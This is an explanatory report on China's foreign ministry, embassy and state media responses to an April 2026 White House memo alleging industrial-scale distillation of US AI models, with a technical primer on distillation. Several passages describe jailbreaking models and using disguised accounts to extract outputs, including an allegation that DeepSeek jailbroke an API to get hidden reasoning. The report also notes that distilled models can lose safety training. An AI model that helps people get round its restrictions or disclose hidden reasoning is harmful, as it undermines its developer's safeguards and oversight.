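# China's official response to the April 2026 US accusation of AI model distillation

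## Distillation and the White House accusation of 23 April 2026

On 23 April 2026 the White House accused organisations based mainly in China of copying American artificial intelligence (AI) models on an industrial scale through distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. The next day Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, called the accusation groundless. The dispute is partly about which companies did what and how much it helped them. It is also about how to classify the conduct, since major AI developers routinely distil their own models without objection.

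### How distillation works

In distillation, a model called the student learns from the outputs of another, called the teacher. The teacher is usually larger and more expensive to run. *KDFP* (2026), a technical paper on distillation in language models, credits the idea to Bucilua and colleagues, who in 2006 trained small classifiers on synthetic data from a larger model. The name and the classic method come from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), by the Google researchers Hinton, Vinyals and Dean.

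Hinton and colleagues observed that a trained model's output contains more information than its top answer. An image classifier shown a photograph of a BMW will give nearly all the probability to "BMW", a tiny probability to "garbage truck", and a far smaller one to "carrot". The ratio between those two mistakes reflects what the model has learned about which things look alike, and a plain label doesn't include that information. So they trained the student to match all of the teacher's probabilities, which they called soft targets.

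The snag is that probabilities very close to zero have almost no influence on training. Their solution was to flatten the spread first. A classifier computes a raw score $z_i$ for each class $i$ (engineers call it a logit) and converts the scores into probabilities $q_i$:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

$T$ is the "temperature", normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even, so the small ones become large enough to learn from. The teacher and student use the same high temperature during training, and the student uses 1 afterwards.

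Where the correct labels are available, the student trains on those too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the combined loss, the number that training tries to make small, as one formula:

$$L = \alpha\, T^2\, \mathrm{KL}\!\left(P_{\text{teacher}}^{(T)} \,\|\, P_{\text{student}}^{(T)}\right) + (1-\alpha)\, \mathrm{CE}\!\left(y, P_{\text{student}}^{(1)}\right)$$

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's softened probabilities $P$ are from the teacher's. The second, the cross-entropy, penalises the student for giving a low probability to the correct label $y$. The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms, and Hinton and colleagues got their best results with much less weight on the labels than on the teacher. The factor $T^2$ compensates for high temperature, which weakens the teacher's influence on the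 student by about the same factor.

Some invented numbers show the formula at work. Suppose the teacher and a half-trained student both process the BMW photograph, with these scores:

| Class | Teacher's score | Teacher, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 5 | Student's score | Student, T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 10 | 99.75% | 69.6% | 5 | 47.7% |
| Garbage truck | 4 | 0.25% | 21.0% | 2 | 26.2% |
| Carrot | 0 | 0.005% | 9.4% | 2 | 26.2% |

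The divergence between the two T = 5 columns is about 0.121, and multiplying by 25 gives 3.02. The student gives "BMW" 91% at temperature 1, so the label term is only 0.095. With $\alpha$ at 0.9, the loss is about 2.73, nearly all of it from the divergence term. Training then corrects each score in proportion to the gap between the student's softened probability and the teacher's. That gap is about 17 percentage points for the carrot and about 5 for the garbage truck, so training lowers the carrot score roughly three times as much. With "BMW" as the only target, it would have corrected both scores by the same amount.

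On a standard set of handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues' large network made 67 errors on the test images and a smaller network made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's soft targets, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training data. After they adjusted a single parameter, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. The large network's probabilities for images of other digits had carried information about what a 3 looks like.

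### What an outsider can do with a closed model

Classic distillation requires the teacher model's probabilities, which outsiders rarely get. Companies sell access to most frontier models (the most capable at a given time) through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send text and receive text back. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, stay on the company's servers.

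What remains is to collect the written answers and train on those. Researchers call this black-box distillation, and *SODA* (2026), a paper proposing a new variant, describes the usual form of it as fine-tuning the student on text that the teacher has generated. For a prompt $x$ and a teacher's answer made up of tokens (words or pieces of words) $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the student minimises

$$L = -\sum_t \log q\,(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

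where $q$ is the probability the student gives to each next token of the teacher's answer. In plain terms, the student practises until the teacher's answer is the one it would probably have written itself. The experiment in *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) is a simple case. The researchers sent prompts to a teacher, kept 4,000 of its answers for training, and fine-tuned a smaller set of added parameters in the student on the resulting pairs. The student never had access to the teacher's weights, probabilities or training data.

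This version is cruder. In the BMW example, the outsider sees the word "BMW" and never learns about the 0.25% for the garbage truck. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists that loss as a drawback of working through an API, and adds that the teacher's ability limits the student's. Long answers recover part of the lost information because the student learns a little from each word, and answers that include the teacher's reasoning recover more. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) cites several recent projects that train students on a teacher's written reasoning for this purpose. Developers of reasoning models typically hide most of that reasoning from customers.

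On 22 April, the day before the White House accusation, Helen Toner told senators that one common use of distillation today is to produce training data (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). Toner is interim head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former member of OpenAI's board. She said distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of building a model, but cannot be used to steal a whole model. That would require the model's weights, which probably take up several terabytes for a leading model. "Copying" therefore slightly overstates what Washington alleges, because the student model learns only some of the teacher's behaviour, on the subjects the teacher was asked about.

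### What the April memo alleges and orders

The White House document is a memorandum, NSTM-4, titled "Adversarial Distillation of American AI Models". Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, signed it and addressed it to the heads of federal departments and agencies. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) called it the first major US response to complaints from Silicon Valley, where OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reported distillation campaigns in February.

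*U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) reproduces the central passage. Kratsios accused foreign "entities", most of them in China, of running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil the leading American models. He described two methods in general terms: using tens of thousands of accounts that disguise who is using the model, and "jailbreaking", or prompting a model in ways that get around its restrictions. He wrote that these campaigns "systematically extract capabilities from American AI models".

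The White House memo calls the accused "entities". Defense One's *China has ‘deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns’ to steal US AI models* (2026) noted that the memo does not cite any specific company, and the passage does not accuse the Chinese government of directing anyone. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had gone further a week earlier, calling the conduct "systematic, state-adjacent, and strategically directed" in a report that ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes. The White House became more specific in July, when a senior official accused the Beijing company Moonshot AI of covertly distilling an Anthropic model to build its own Kimi K3, according to Johnson (2026) in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*.

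The April memo makes a modest claim about proof. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, a legal analysis that favours tougher action, reports that the memo claims the government has *information indicating* that the campaigns are happening. Kratsios put it more strongly on X the same day. In a post quoted by the trade outlet MeriTalk, he wrote that "The U.S. has evidence" and referred to campaigns "to steal American AI". The government may well hold intelligence it cannot publish, but Just Security concedes that the public debate had so far rested on disclosures by the American companies that say they are the victims.

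Kratsios also conceded that models built this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original". He wrote that they do, however, let foreign developers release products that seem comparable "on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost".

The memo commits the administration to four things:

1. Share information with American AI companies about attempts at large-scale distillation, including the tactics and the actors involved.
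2. Enable companies to coordinate better with one another against such campaigns.
3. Work with industry on best practices to "identify, mitigate, and remediate" them, and on stronger defences.
4. "Explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable.

The first three are defensive and borrow from cybersecurity, where governments and companies have pooled warnings about attackers for years. The second addresses an obstacle to sharing information. American AI companies are competitors, and Just Security reports that uncertainty about antitrust law was limiting what they told each other about suspicious accounts. The memo does not remove that uncertainty, and the Just Security article calls for the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to issue guidance that would.

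The fourth commitment is the only one aimed at anybody in China, and it is deliberately vague. It commits the government to "explore" penalties, but not to impose any. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, told reporters that export controls, diplomatic protests and tailored technology restrictions were all possible. Just Security defends the vagueness as leverage, arguing that Chinese companies have a reason to change course while Washington can still withhold the penalties. Uren was more skeptical and compared the list to the measures that had failed to stop two decades of Chinese intellectual property theft.

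He also noted that the memo does not mention strengthening export controls on advanced chips, which he considers Washington's most effective tool. He guessed that the reason was diplomatic, since a quarrel over chips could have upset President Donald Trump's planned meeting with President Xi Jinping in Beijing. The Next Web dated that summit to 14 May, three weeks after the memo. His explanation is plausible, though inferred from timing, and would also explain why the memo names no company.

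### Washington's case in its own terms

The strongest version of the American argument rests on how the outputs were obtained, who paid for the research behind them, and how distillation affects safety.

The alleged covert access is the hardest part to excuse. AI companies' terms of service often forbid customers from using a model's answers to train a rival model. Toner reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had each judged the activity they detected to be a breach of their terms. Anthropic also bars customers in China. Someone who had merely misread the terms would have no reason to spread traffic over thousands of accounts under false identities, so concealment on that scale, if it happened, is good evidence that the people responsible knew they lacked permission. It does not establish that they committed theft in the legal sense. Toner called the conduct a contractual violation and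 said only that recreating a competitor's training data "could potentially" count as acquiring trade secrets by improper means.

The economic argument is about free-riding. Developing a frontier model requires enormous spending on research staff, experiments and computing, most of it before the first sale. A competitor that trains on the finished model's answers avoids part of that spending and can charge less. If this happens often enough, the original developer cannot recover its costs, and investors have less reason to fund the next model. *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a policy memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, makes this case. It adds that distillation complicates chip export controls, because the controls limit how much computing a Chinese company can do, while distillation lets it benefit from computing that somebody else has already done.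 Kratsios tied his memo to the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which had called for "preventing our adversaries from free-riding on our innovation and investment". His concession about performance does little to weaken this argument, because a somewhat worse but far cheaper product can still take customers from the original.

How much money is at stake depends on how much distillation contributes to China's progress, and American officials disagree with American experts about that. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a joint report published in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Toner thought distillation was unlikely to be even the main factor.

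The safety argument is that a student model learns only what is in its training data. If the data consists of a teacher's answers about programming, the student learns to program, but it does not learn to refuse to help with a cyberattack unless the data also includes the teacher's refusals. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that represents the leading American developers, warns that students can keep strong coding abilities "while having learned little, if any, of the safety training". Releasing such a model openly increases the risk, because anyone can download and adapt its trained parameters and no one can recall it afterward. Many Chinese developers release their models this way, as open-weight models.

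Kratsios went further, writing that the campaigns allow foreign actors to "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models and to undo the mechanisms that keep them "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". The way distillation works supports the claim that safeguards can be lost by omission, although a developer can always add its own safety training. It cannot establish that anyone stripped them deliberately, which is a claim about intent. The phrase about neutrality also reflects American domestic politics, where the administration objects to AI it regards as biased.

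According to MeriTalk, the memo calls distillation a "vital part" of the AI ecosystem and applies the word "unacceptable" only to efforts that aim to undermine American research and development. The Frontier Model Forum makes a similar but more usable distinction. It treats distillation as authorised when a company does it in-house or when the teacher model has a permissive licence, and as adversarial when it involves covert access and, often, a breach of the developer's terms. Toner's examples of acceptable distillation are Google's Gemini Flash models, distilled from its larger Gemini models, and academic research on commercial models by people who have no plans to compete with them.

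So the line depends on permission, concealment and purpose, and the training procedure can be identical on both sides of it. Proving a case therefore requires showing whose model was the teacher and on what terms it was used, not just that a company used distillation. DeepSeek, the Chinese company that OpenAI and Anthropic had both accused, published its V4 model the day after the memo, along with a paper that Asia Times says describes distillation from ten teacher models. That open account of a standard technique neither supports nor answers the White House's charge. The line also gives the teacher model's owner considerable power, because the owner writes the terms of service.

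Kratsios used the distinction to attack the reputation of Chinese open-weight models in particular, writing in the memo that there is "nothing open about supposedly open models" that come from "malicious exploitation". Openness is a large part of what Chinese developers offer the rest of the world, so he was doing more than protecting American companies from a loss. He was presenting that openness, in these cases, as a cover for taking from those companies.

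### Who speaks for China

The memo went to American agencies. Uren cites a Reuters report that the State Department had separately sent China a démarche, a formal diplomatic protest, and had told its posts abroad to raise the subject with host governments.

Four kinds of Chinese source comment on disputes like this one, and they differ in role and authority. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs usually responds first. Its spokespersons, including Guo Jiakun, take questions at regular press conferences, and the ministry publishes transcripts in Chinese and English. Their answers are the government's position on the record. They tend to be short and repeat set phrases, so a change in wording is worth noticing. Because the spokespersons respond to reporters' questions, the lack of a statement sometimes means that no one asked.

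The Chinese embassy in Washington is part of the same ministry and handles the American press. Reporters writing about an accusation against China ask the embassy for comment before they publish, so its replies often reach American readers first. These replies can be blunter than the ministry's statements in Beijing.

The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) handles trade disputes and many of China's countermeasures, including export controls and the "unreliable entity list" of foreign companies that face restrictions. A foreign ministry spokesperson can reject an accusation without following it with action, but a commerce ministry statement may mean that the ministry is preparing to act, and companies with business in China read its statements with that in mind.

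State media have the most freedom in what they say but the least authority, because an editorial does not commit the government to anything. Xinhua is the state news agency, *People's Daily* is the Communist Party's newspaper, and the *Global Times* is a more combative newspaper from the same publisher. They report what the ministries say, and they also carry editorials and interviews with scholars that make arguments official spokespeople leave out.

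## What the foreign ministry and the embassy said

The foreign ministry answered the White House in three sentences at its regular press conference in Beijing on 24 April 2026. In the ministry's official English transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on April 24, 2026* (2026), the answer comes between a question about Finland's attitude to Chinese trade and one about two pandas bound for Atlanta.

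A Bloomberg reporter told Guo that the White House had accused China of "industrial-scale stealing" of American AI intellectual property, and asked for a comment. This was shorthand for the memo's charge that "entities" based mainly in China had distilled American models. Many other journalists used the same shorthand, including Alper and Khanna of Reuters, who opened their 23 April story in nearly the same terms. Guo was therefore responding to Bloomberg's wording, which accused China itself of theft.

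### Guo's answer, clause by clause

Guo began by calling the allegations "groundless". Taken literally, the word means that Washington had no basis for its claim, not that no Chinese company had trained a model on an American model's answers. His listeners will have taken it as a flat denial, and he surely meant it as one. But a spokesperson can call a charge groundless without asking any company what it did, and nothing in his answer suggests that the ministry had asked. Washington could refute the literal claim by publishing good evidence, but testing the broader denial would require knowing what is in the companies' training data.

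In the same sentence, Guo turned from evidence to motive, calling the allegations "deliberate attacks on China's development and progress in the AI industry". This does little to strengthen the denial, since a government can make a true accusation for hostile reasons. It does add the complaint that Washington was refusing Chinese engineers credit for their own work. How fair that complaint is depends on how much distillation contributed to Chinese models, which Guo did not discuss.

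Guo then said that China "firmly rejects" the allegations and urged the United States to "respect facts, discard bias" and "stop its containment on China's sci-tech development". The memo imposed no penalty, so "containment" must refer to something wider, most plausibly the American export controls on advanced chips, which were also in the news that week. In January, the Trump administration had approved sales of powerful Nvidia chips to China, with conditions, but Alper and Khanna reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had indicated on 22 April that none had shipped yet. Guo was treating the memo as part of a long campaign against Chinese technology, a view that makes the accuracy of this particular accusation secondary.

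Guo firmly rejected the accusation but kept it separate from the rest of China's relationship with the United States. He finished by asking Washington to "choose the course of action conducive to sci-tech exchanges and cooperation" between the two countries. When Bloomberg next asked about the pandas and what their trip meant for the expected meeting between Xi and Trump, he replied that pandas were "emissaries and bridges for friendship".

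### The Chinese original and its translations

Guo spoke in Chinese, and several English versions of his answer circulated within hours. They differ enough that readers of different outlets could have understood his demands differently.

The Chinese forum enfamily (2026), which is for people learning English, posted the Chinese text beside the ministry's English in *【双语】外交部例行记者会 / MFA Regular Press Conference (2026年4月24日)*. It took the text from the WeChat account of the ministry spokesperson's office. The English half matches the transcript on the ministry's website, which is a good reason to trust the Chinese half. The answer is two sentences long in Chinese. The ministry's Chinese version of Bloomberg's question differs slightly from the English one. "Industrial-scale" becomes 大规模, which means only "large-scale", and the verb for stealing, 窃取, appears in quotation marks. Such marks often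 signal distance from a word in Chinese official texts, and the English transcript has none.

Four phrases carry the answer:

- 毫无根据 (*háowú gēnjù*) means "without the slightest basis". 根据 is a basis or grounds, and 毫无 makes the absence total.
- 污蔑抹黑 (*wūmiè mǒhēi*) joins two verbs. 污蔑 is to slander. 抹黑 is to discredit, and literally to smear something black.
- 坚决反对 (*jiānjué fǎnduì*), "firmly oppose", is a stock phrase of Chinese diplomacy.
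- 科技遏压 (*kējì èyā*) is the hard one. 科技 is "science and technology". 遏压 reads as a compression of two common words, 遏制 (*èzhì*), to contain, and 打压 (*dǎyā*), to suppress.

The English versions came from different translators. *China calls US accusations of AI technology theft 'baseless'* (The Peninsula, 2026) carried the French agency AFP's version, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (O'Brien, 2026) carried the American agency AP's, and *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (China Daily, 2026) carried Xinhua's. The table shows them beside the ministry's own.

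| Chinese | Literal sense | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Xinhua, in China Daily | AFP, in The Peninsula | AP, by O'Brien |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 毫无根据 | without any basis | groundless | utterly groundless | entirely baseless | groundless |
| 污蔑抹黑 | slander and smearing | deliberate attacks | smear and defamation | slanderous smear | smearing |
| 坚决反对 | firmly opposes | firmly rejects | firmly opposes | firmly opposes | firmly opposes |
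| 科技遏压 | technological containment and suppression | containment | technological coercion | technological containment and suppression | suppressing |
| 多做…的事 | do more things that… | choose the course of action | do more things | do more | do more |

AFP's translation is the closest overall. It keeps the force of 毫无, conveys both halves of 污蔑抹黑, and is the only one to translate both halves of 遏压. The ministry's "containment" and AP's "suppressing" each translate one half of that word, so both are defensible. Xinhua translates the slander accurately, but not the demand. To coerce someone is to use threats to make them do something, and the usual Chinese word for that is 胁迫 (*xiépò*). 香港中通社, the Hong Kong news agency that published *中方：美方勿抹黑中國人工智能發展成果* (2026), used 胁迫, in traditional characters, in a 2022 headline about an American official accusing China of "economic coercion".

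The ministry's own English translation is among the looser ones. Nothing in the Chinese corresponds to "deliberate", although slander usually implies intent, and "attacks" is vaguer than "slander". The Chinese also refers to slander of the industry's *achievements* (成就), which the ministry translated as "development and progress". This is still the ministry's official English, and the embassy in Washington used the phrase in September, according to *China Rejects US Accusations Regarding AI, Calls It Deliberate Attack* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet.

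The phrase "technological coercion" probably came from state journalists translating Guo's Chinese themselves, before an official English version was available. Zhou's *China urges US to abandon bias following AI IP claims* (2026), in *China Daily*, used the phrase and carries a time of 17:26 Beijing time. Xinhua's version was online by 17:38, and the ministry's English transcript carries an update time of 19:19. *China urges US to stop technological coercion, says spokesperson* (2026), from the state broadcaster CGTN, is stamped 20:40, more than an hour after the transcript, but still has "coercion". CGTN's editors either had not looked at the ministry's wording or did not think the difference worth correcting.

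There is no direct evidence that anyone chose Xinhua's phrase as a retort to the United States, though it sounds like one to English readers. A translator working quickly on an uncommon compound is enough to explain it. The phrase sounds like a retort because American politicians often accuse China of coercion. That same week, O'Brien reported, Representative Bill Huizenga, who sponsored a bill to punish model extraction, had called the practice "the latest frontier of Chinese economic coercion".

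Translating Guo's words as a charge of coercion changes his accusation against Washington. Coercion implies that the United States was threatening China to get something from it. Guo said in Chinese that the United States was holding Chinese technology down, which can happen without coercion, just as coercion can happen without it. Zhou's report also has a minor slip where Guo says that the American remarks "have no evidence", because 根据, the word he used, is slightly broader than "evidence".

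### What Guo left out

Guo did not mention distillation, partly because the Bloomberg reporter had not mentioned it either. But the word was in the memo's title, and raising it would have given him his easiest argument. Some distillation is legitimate even according to the memo, so he could have said that Washington was criminalising ordinary engineering. The commerce ministry (MOFCOM) did use the term later in the year, in its statement on American plans to investigate and sanction Chinese AI companies.

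Guo named no company and defended none. DeepSeek had released its long-awaited new model only hours earlier, as The Peninsula noted, and he could have cited it as an example of the Chinese achievements he said were being slandered. Bloomberg had said that the White House accused *China*, and Guo could also have replied that the memo did not accuse the Chinese government of anything and that private companies answer for their own conduct. Because he did not challenge the reporter's framing, he treated a charge against some companies as a charge against the country. This made his defence more stirring, but it also tied the government to whatever the companies did.

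There is no counter-evidence in the answer either, and no mention of intellectual property, the subject of the question.

The omissions do not amount to an admission, as Guo also gave short answers to other awkward questions that afternoon. When the BBC asked how the medical data of half a million participants in a British health study had ended up for sale on the Chinese internet, he said in one sentence that the government protects personal information in accordance with the law. He responded to Trump's suggestion that an Iranian ship had carried a "gift" from China by rejecting any assertion that lacks "factual evidence", and added a line about normal trade. His longest answers went to Chinese state media, which asked about space exploration and Japanese militarism. He normally gave a bare denial to a hostile question when the ministry had nothing it wished to add. Because of the omissions,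 though, his answer on distillation shows only that the ministry objects to the accusation, not whether Moonshot or DeepSeek used American models without permission.

### The embassy's different emphasis

The embassy in Washington had replied before Guo did. On 23 April it told Reuters that it opposed "the baseless allegations" and that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights". In O'Brien's report, which has the fullest version of the embassy's response, its spokesperson, Liu Pengyu, objected to "the unjustified suppression of Chinese companies by the U.S." and said that China had always promoted scientific and technological progress "through cooperation and healthy competition". The American Conservative's *U.S. Accuses China of ‘Industrial-Scale’ AI theft*, which summarises a *Financial Times* report, says that he called the accusations "pure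 slander".

"Pure slander" sounds much blunter than the ministry's English transcript, but hardly blunter than Guo's original Chinese, which used the word 污蔑 ("slander").

The main difference is that Guo presented China's AI industry, as a national achievement, as the victim, while Liu presented Chinese companies as the victim and came closer to the American complaint. Liu spoke about intellectual property, which Guo did not, and his phrase about healthy competition touches on the American argument about free-riding because it implies that Chinese companies win customers fairly. The most likely reason is that Liu was writing for American newspapers, whose readers may care little about slights to Chinese pride but do care whether companies compete by the rules.

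Liu's statement about intellectual property describes what the Chinese government values, which doesn't rule out a company in China opening thousands of accounts under false names. Like Guo, Liu did not address the conduct itself.

### What was formula and what was new

Earlier ministry answers on similar subjects show how much of Guo's answer was stock wording. Reporters had already asked the ministry about distillation once that year, on 24 February, when AFP told another spokesperson, Mao Ning, that Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of illegally extracting capabilities from its Claude chatbot, and asked for a comment. Mao's full reply, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on February 24, 2026* (2026), was "I'm not familiar with that."

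Mao effectively declined to answer the question about distillation, on which she had no stated position to cite. At the same session, Reuters asked her whether DeepSeek had trained a model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips in possible violation of American export controls. She said she was not familiar with that either, but added that China had made its position on chip exports clear more than once.

The most important change on 24 April was that the ministry responded at all. Two months earlier, an American company had named three Chinese companies and described what they had allegedly done, and the ministry did not respond. In April the White House made a vaguer accusation that named nobody, and the ministry called it slander. The obvious explanation is that a foreign ministry can ignore a quarrel between companies, but not an accusation from another government that the press was reporting as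 an accusation against China.

Guo had already defended China's achievements on 22 April, the day before the memo, when the state newspaper *China Daily* asked him, in a question that mentioned AI, about countries that accuse China of "stealing" advanced technology. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on April 22, 2026* (2026), he replied that China had for years filed more international patent applications than any other country, and that it had set up 81 national centres for protecting intellectual property, 50 fast-track centres and 99 platforms offering guidance on disputes abroad. He called talk of Chinese theft "nothing but baseless narratives", saying that China's development came from its own effort and from international cooperation.

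Two days later he had all of this available but used only the conclusion. Perhaps he thought the figures were irrelevant to the new charge. If so, he was right, because the number of patents a country files is good evidence of its capacity to invent but doesn't show whether particular companies got round an American developer's restrictions.

The call for cooperation in Guo's last clause repeats, more politely, the theme of an even earlier statement by Mao. On 10 April she criticised a US House committee for setting up an email address for academics to report research partnerships with entities tied to China's defence or industrial base. According to Xinhua's *China denounces U.S. move to sabotage bilateral normal sci-tech exchanges, cooperation* (2026), she said that sabotaging normal scientific exchange would only dampen American innovation.

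The foreign ministry's answers on chips are the most useful comparison, because they show what he chose not to say. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department issued guidance saying that use of Huawei's Ascend AI chips risked violating American export controls, and warned about the use of American chips to train Chinese AI models. Lin Jian, the ministry's spokesperson that day, responded with several arguments, recorded in the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on May 16, 2025* (2025). He said the United States was stretching the idea of national security too far and abusing its export controls and "long-arm jurisdiction", the Chinese term for applying American law to conduct in other countries. He said this broke market rules, disrupted supply chains and harmed the lawful interests of Chinese businesses. He demanded an end to "egregious suppression"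 of Chinese technology companies and promised that China would take "firm measures" to defend them.

Lin also used the word "groundlessly" and said that China "firmly opposes" the American action. Both answers include the complaint that Washington holds Chinese technology down, though the English wording varies. Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop suppression of Chinese tech enterprises, AI industry* (2025) used "suppression" when reporting Lin's words at the time, so "coercion" was not the agency's fixed term for it.

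Guo used none of Lin's arguments about law and markets. That makes sense because those arguments are objections to a rule, and in April 2026 there was no rule, only an accusation. Guo denied it and questioned the motives of the people who made it.

Guo also made no threat in April, and he did not repeat his earlier promise of "resolute actions" to protect Chinese enterprises. He had made that promise in January 2025, after Washington tightened its controls on exports of AI chips and model parameters, as reported in China Daily's *China says to take actions to safeguard interests against US AI restrictions* (2025).

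The coming summit in Beijing may explain why China did not threaten countermeasures. Alper and Khanna wrote that the memo threatened to strain a relationship that a détente in October had calmed, and a promise of countermeasures would have strained it further. Another explanation is that there was nothing yet to counter. China made both of its earlier threats after Washington had issued rules or guidance with consequences for Chinese companies, whereas in the memo it only promised to look into penalties. The second explanation is sufficient by itself, though the summit may well have contributed. Guo's answer would probably read the same either way.

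## The case made by Chinese state media and scholars

On 24 April, Guo denied the accusation and complained about American motives, but gave no reasoning that an outsider could check. Chinese newspapers and academics supplied the reasoning over the next two months. Their writing does not commit the government to a position, so they could discuss distillation by name and use particular companies and models as evidence.

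### The writers and their readers

The *Global Times* responded in April with a report whose headline credits a "Chinese expert" with the view that the accusation reflects "Washington's stigmatization of China's tech progress". The newspaper linked to that report again in September, below its piece *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). The April headline also puts "large-scale theft" in quotation marks, as if quoting the White House, but the phrase is closer to the ministry's Chinese version of Bloomberg's question than to the memo's central passage.

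Liang and Hu (2026) published a longer reply, *U.S. 'Distillation' Hype on China's AI Is Absurd*, on 16 May. It is an English-language article in *Science and Technology Daily*, the newspaper of China's science ministry. The most substantial reply is *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), a paper dated 20 May from Fudan University's AI governance centre in Shanghai. The centre published it in Chinese on WeChat and in English on its own website.

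People's Daily Online, the website of the Communist Party newspaper, ran two articles in English in June about American publicity for a "China AI threat". *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026) appeared on 10 June, and interviews with four scholars (People's Daily Online, 2026) followed on 25 June. The second article doesn't use the word "distillation", but it includes a complaint that Anthropic accused Chinese companies of "illegally" obtaining its data.

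These writers did not all make the same case:

| Argument | Liang and Hu | Fudan University | People's Daily Online, 25 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation is an ordinary technique | No | Yes, at length | No |
| American companies do the same | Raised as a question | Yes, with examples | No |
| China's gains come from its own engineering | Yes, at length | Yes, at length | Briefly, citing patents |
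| The charge protects American companies and prepares sanctions | Sanctions only | Both | Both |

### Distillation as ordinary engineering

The argument that would have helped Guo most is the one that only Fudan University's researchers make in full:

1. Training a model on the outputs of a more capable one is established practice in companies and universities, in the West as well as in China.
2. Anthropic conceded this when it accused three Chinese companies in February, calling distillation a "widely used and legitimate training method" in the same announcement.
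3. A practice that the whole field accepts is not theft, whoever carries it out.
4. So Washington is calling ordinary engineering theft.

Their evidence for the first premise includes Alpaca and Vicuna, two models that researchers at Stanford and Berkeley trained on material from OpenAI's GPT models. They also borrow a description from Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects. He thinks what people now call distillation of language models is better understood as "synthetic data". That label makes the practice sound more innocent because it suggests a raw material that any developer might make or buy. Lambert called Anthropic's accusations "a complex issue". By his account, OpenAI objected in an earlier dispute to how DeepSeek got the data, allegedly by jailbreaking the API to obtain reasoning meant to be hidden from customers.

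The third premise, that distillation is a normal technique, does not answer the charge, because Washington accepts the technique and objects to covert, unauthorised access. The Fudan paper describes the US memo inconsistently. It first reports, correctly, that the memo treats "legitimate" distillation as essential to AI, but later says the memo treats any training on American outputs as a form of copying. The researchers also repeat Anthropic's allegation about fraudulent accounts without disputing it or explaining why it wouldn't matter.

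The Fudan researchers make a narrower, stronger argument that no clear legal precedent establishes whether distilling a competitor's model infringes intellectual property. If so, American officials who call it "theft" are asserting something the courts have not settled. Toner had been similarly cautious about the law in her Senate testimony.

### The double standard

The charge of hypocrisy predates the memo and came from Americans as well as Chinese. When Anthropic published its accusations on 23 February, Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI developer, wrote "How dare they steal the stuff Anthropic stole from human coders??" The next day, Fortune (2026) asked where "industry standard practice begins". Commentators in China repeatedly used the phrase 贼喊捉贼, "the thief crying thief", according to *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy.

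In Fudan University's version, the argument is roughly this:

1. American developers trained their models on other people's work without permission, and American companies now build products on Chinese models.
2. Washington does not treat that as theft.
3. Washington does treat it as theft when Chinese companies learn from American models.
4. So it is applying one rule to American companies and another to Chinese ones.

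The researchers cite Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries as an example of unauthorised training. For an American company using a Chinese model, they cite Composer 2, a coding model that the company behind the Cursor programming tool built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Neither example fits perfectly. Anthropic did face consequences, since an American court let the authors' piracy claims proceed and the company agreed to pay. Moonshot had published Kimi's weights for others to build on, and adapting published weights is different from distilling a closed model.

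Liang and Hu are more cautious. They observe that many American companies keep their models closed and disclose few technical details, so the public knows little about how much those companies distil, or from whom. They add that researchers found that Anthropic's Claude, when asked in Chinese who it was, sometimes answered that DeepSeek had developed it, but they do not claim that Anthropic copied anything. They ask for equal scrutiny of American companies, which would be reasonable even if every American accusation were true.

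American inconsistency undermines Washington's credibility, but it does not show that the accusation is false. The argument still has diplomatic value, because a third country deciding whether to join Washington in acting against Chinese developers may care whether the rule would bind American ones too. State media kept using it, and by August it was the headline of a China Daily editorial, *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026), whose full title continues "blame China but distill its models".

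### Progress from Chinese engineering

Guo had complained that Washington was slandering China's achievements without saying what they were. The scholars and journalists listed them. Put together, their argument runs:

1. Distillation can bring a model close to its teacher's performance on particular tasks, but it cannot transfer the teacher's architecture or the engineering that makes a model cheap to run.
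2. Chinese developers have made many of their most important advances in those areas.
3. Researchers and customers around the world have recognised the results.
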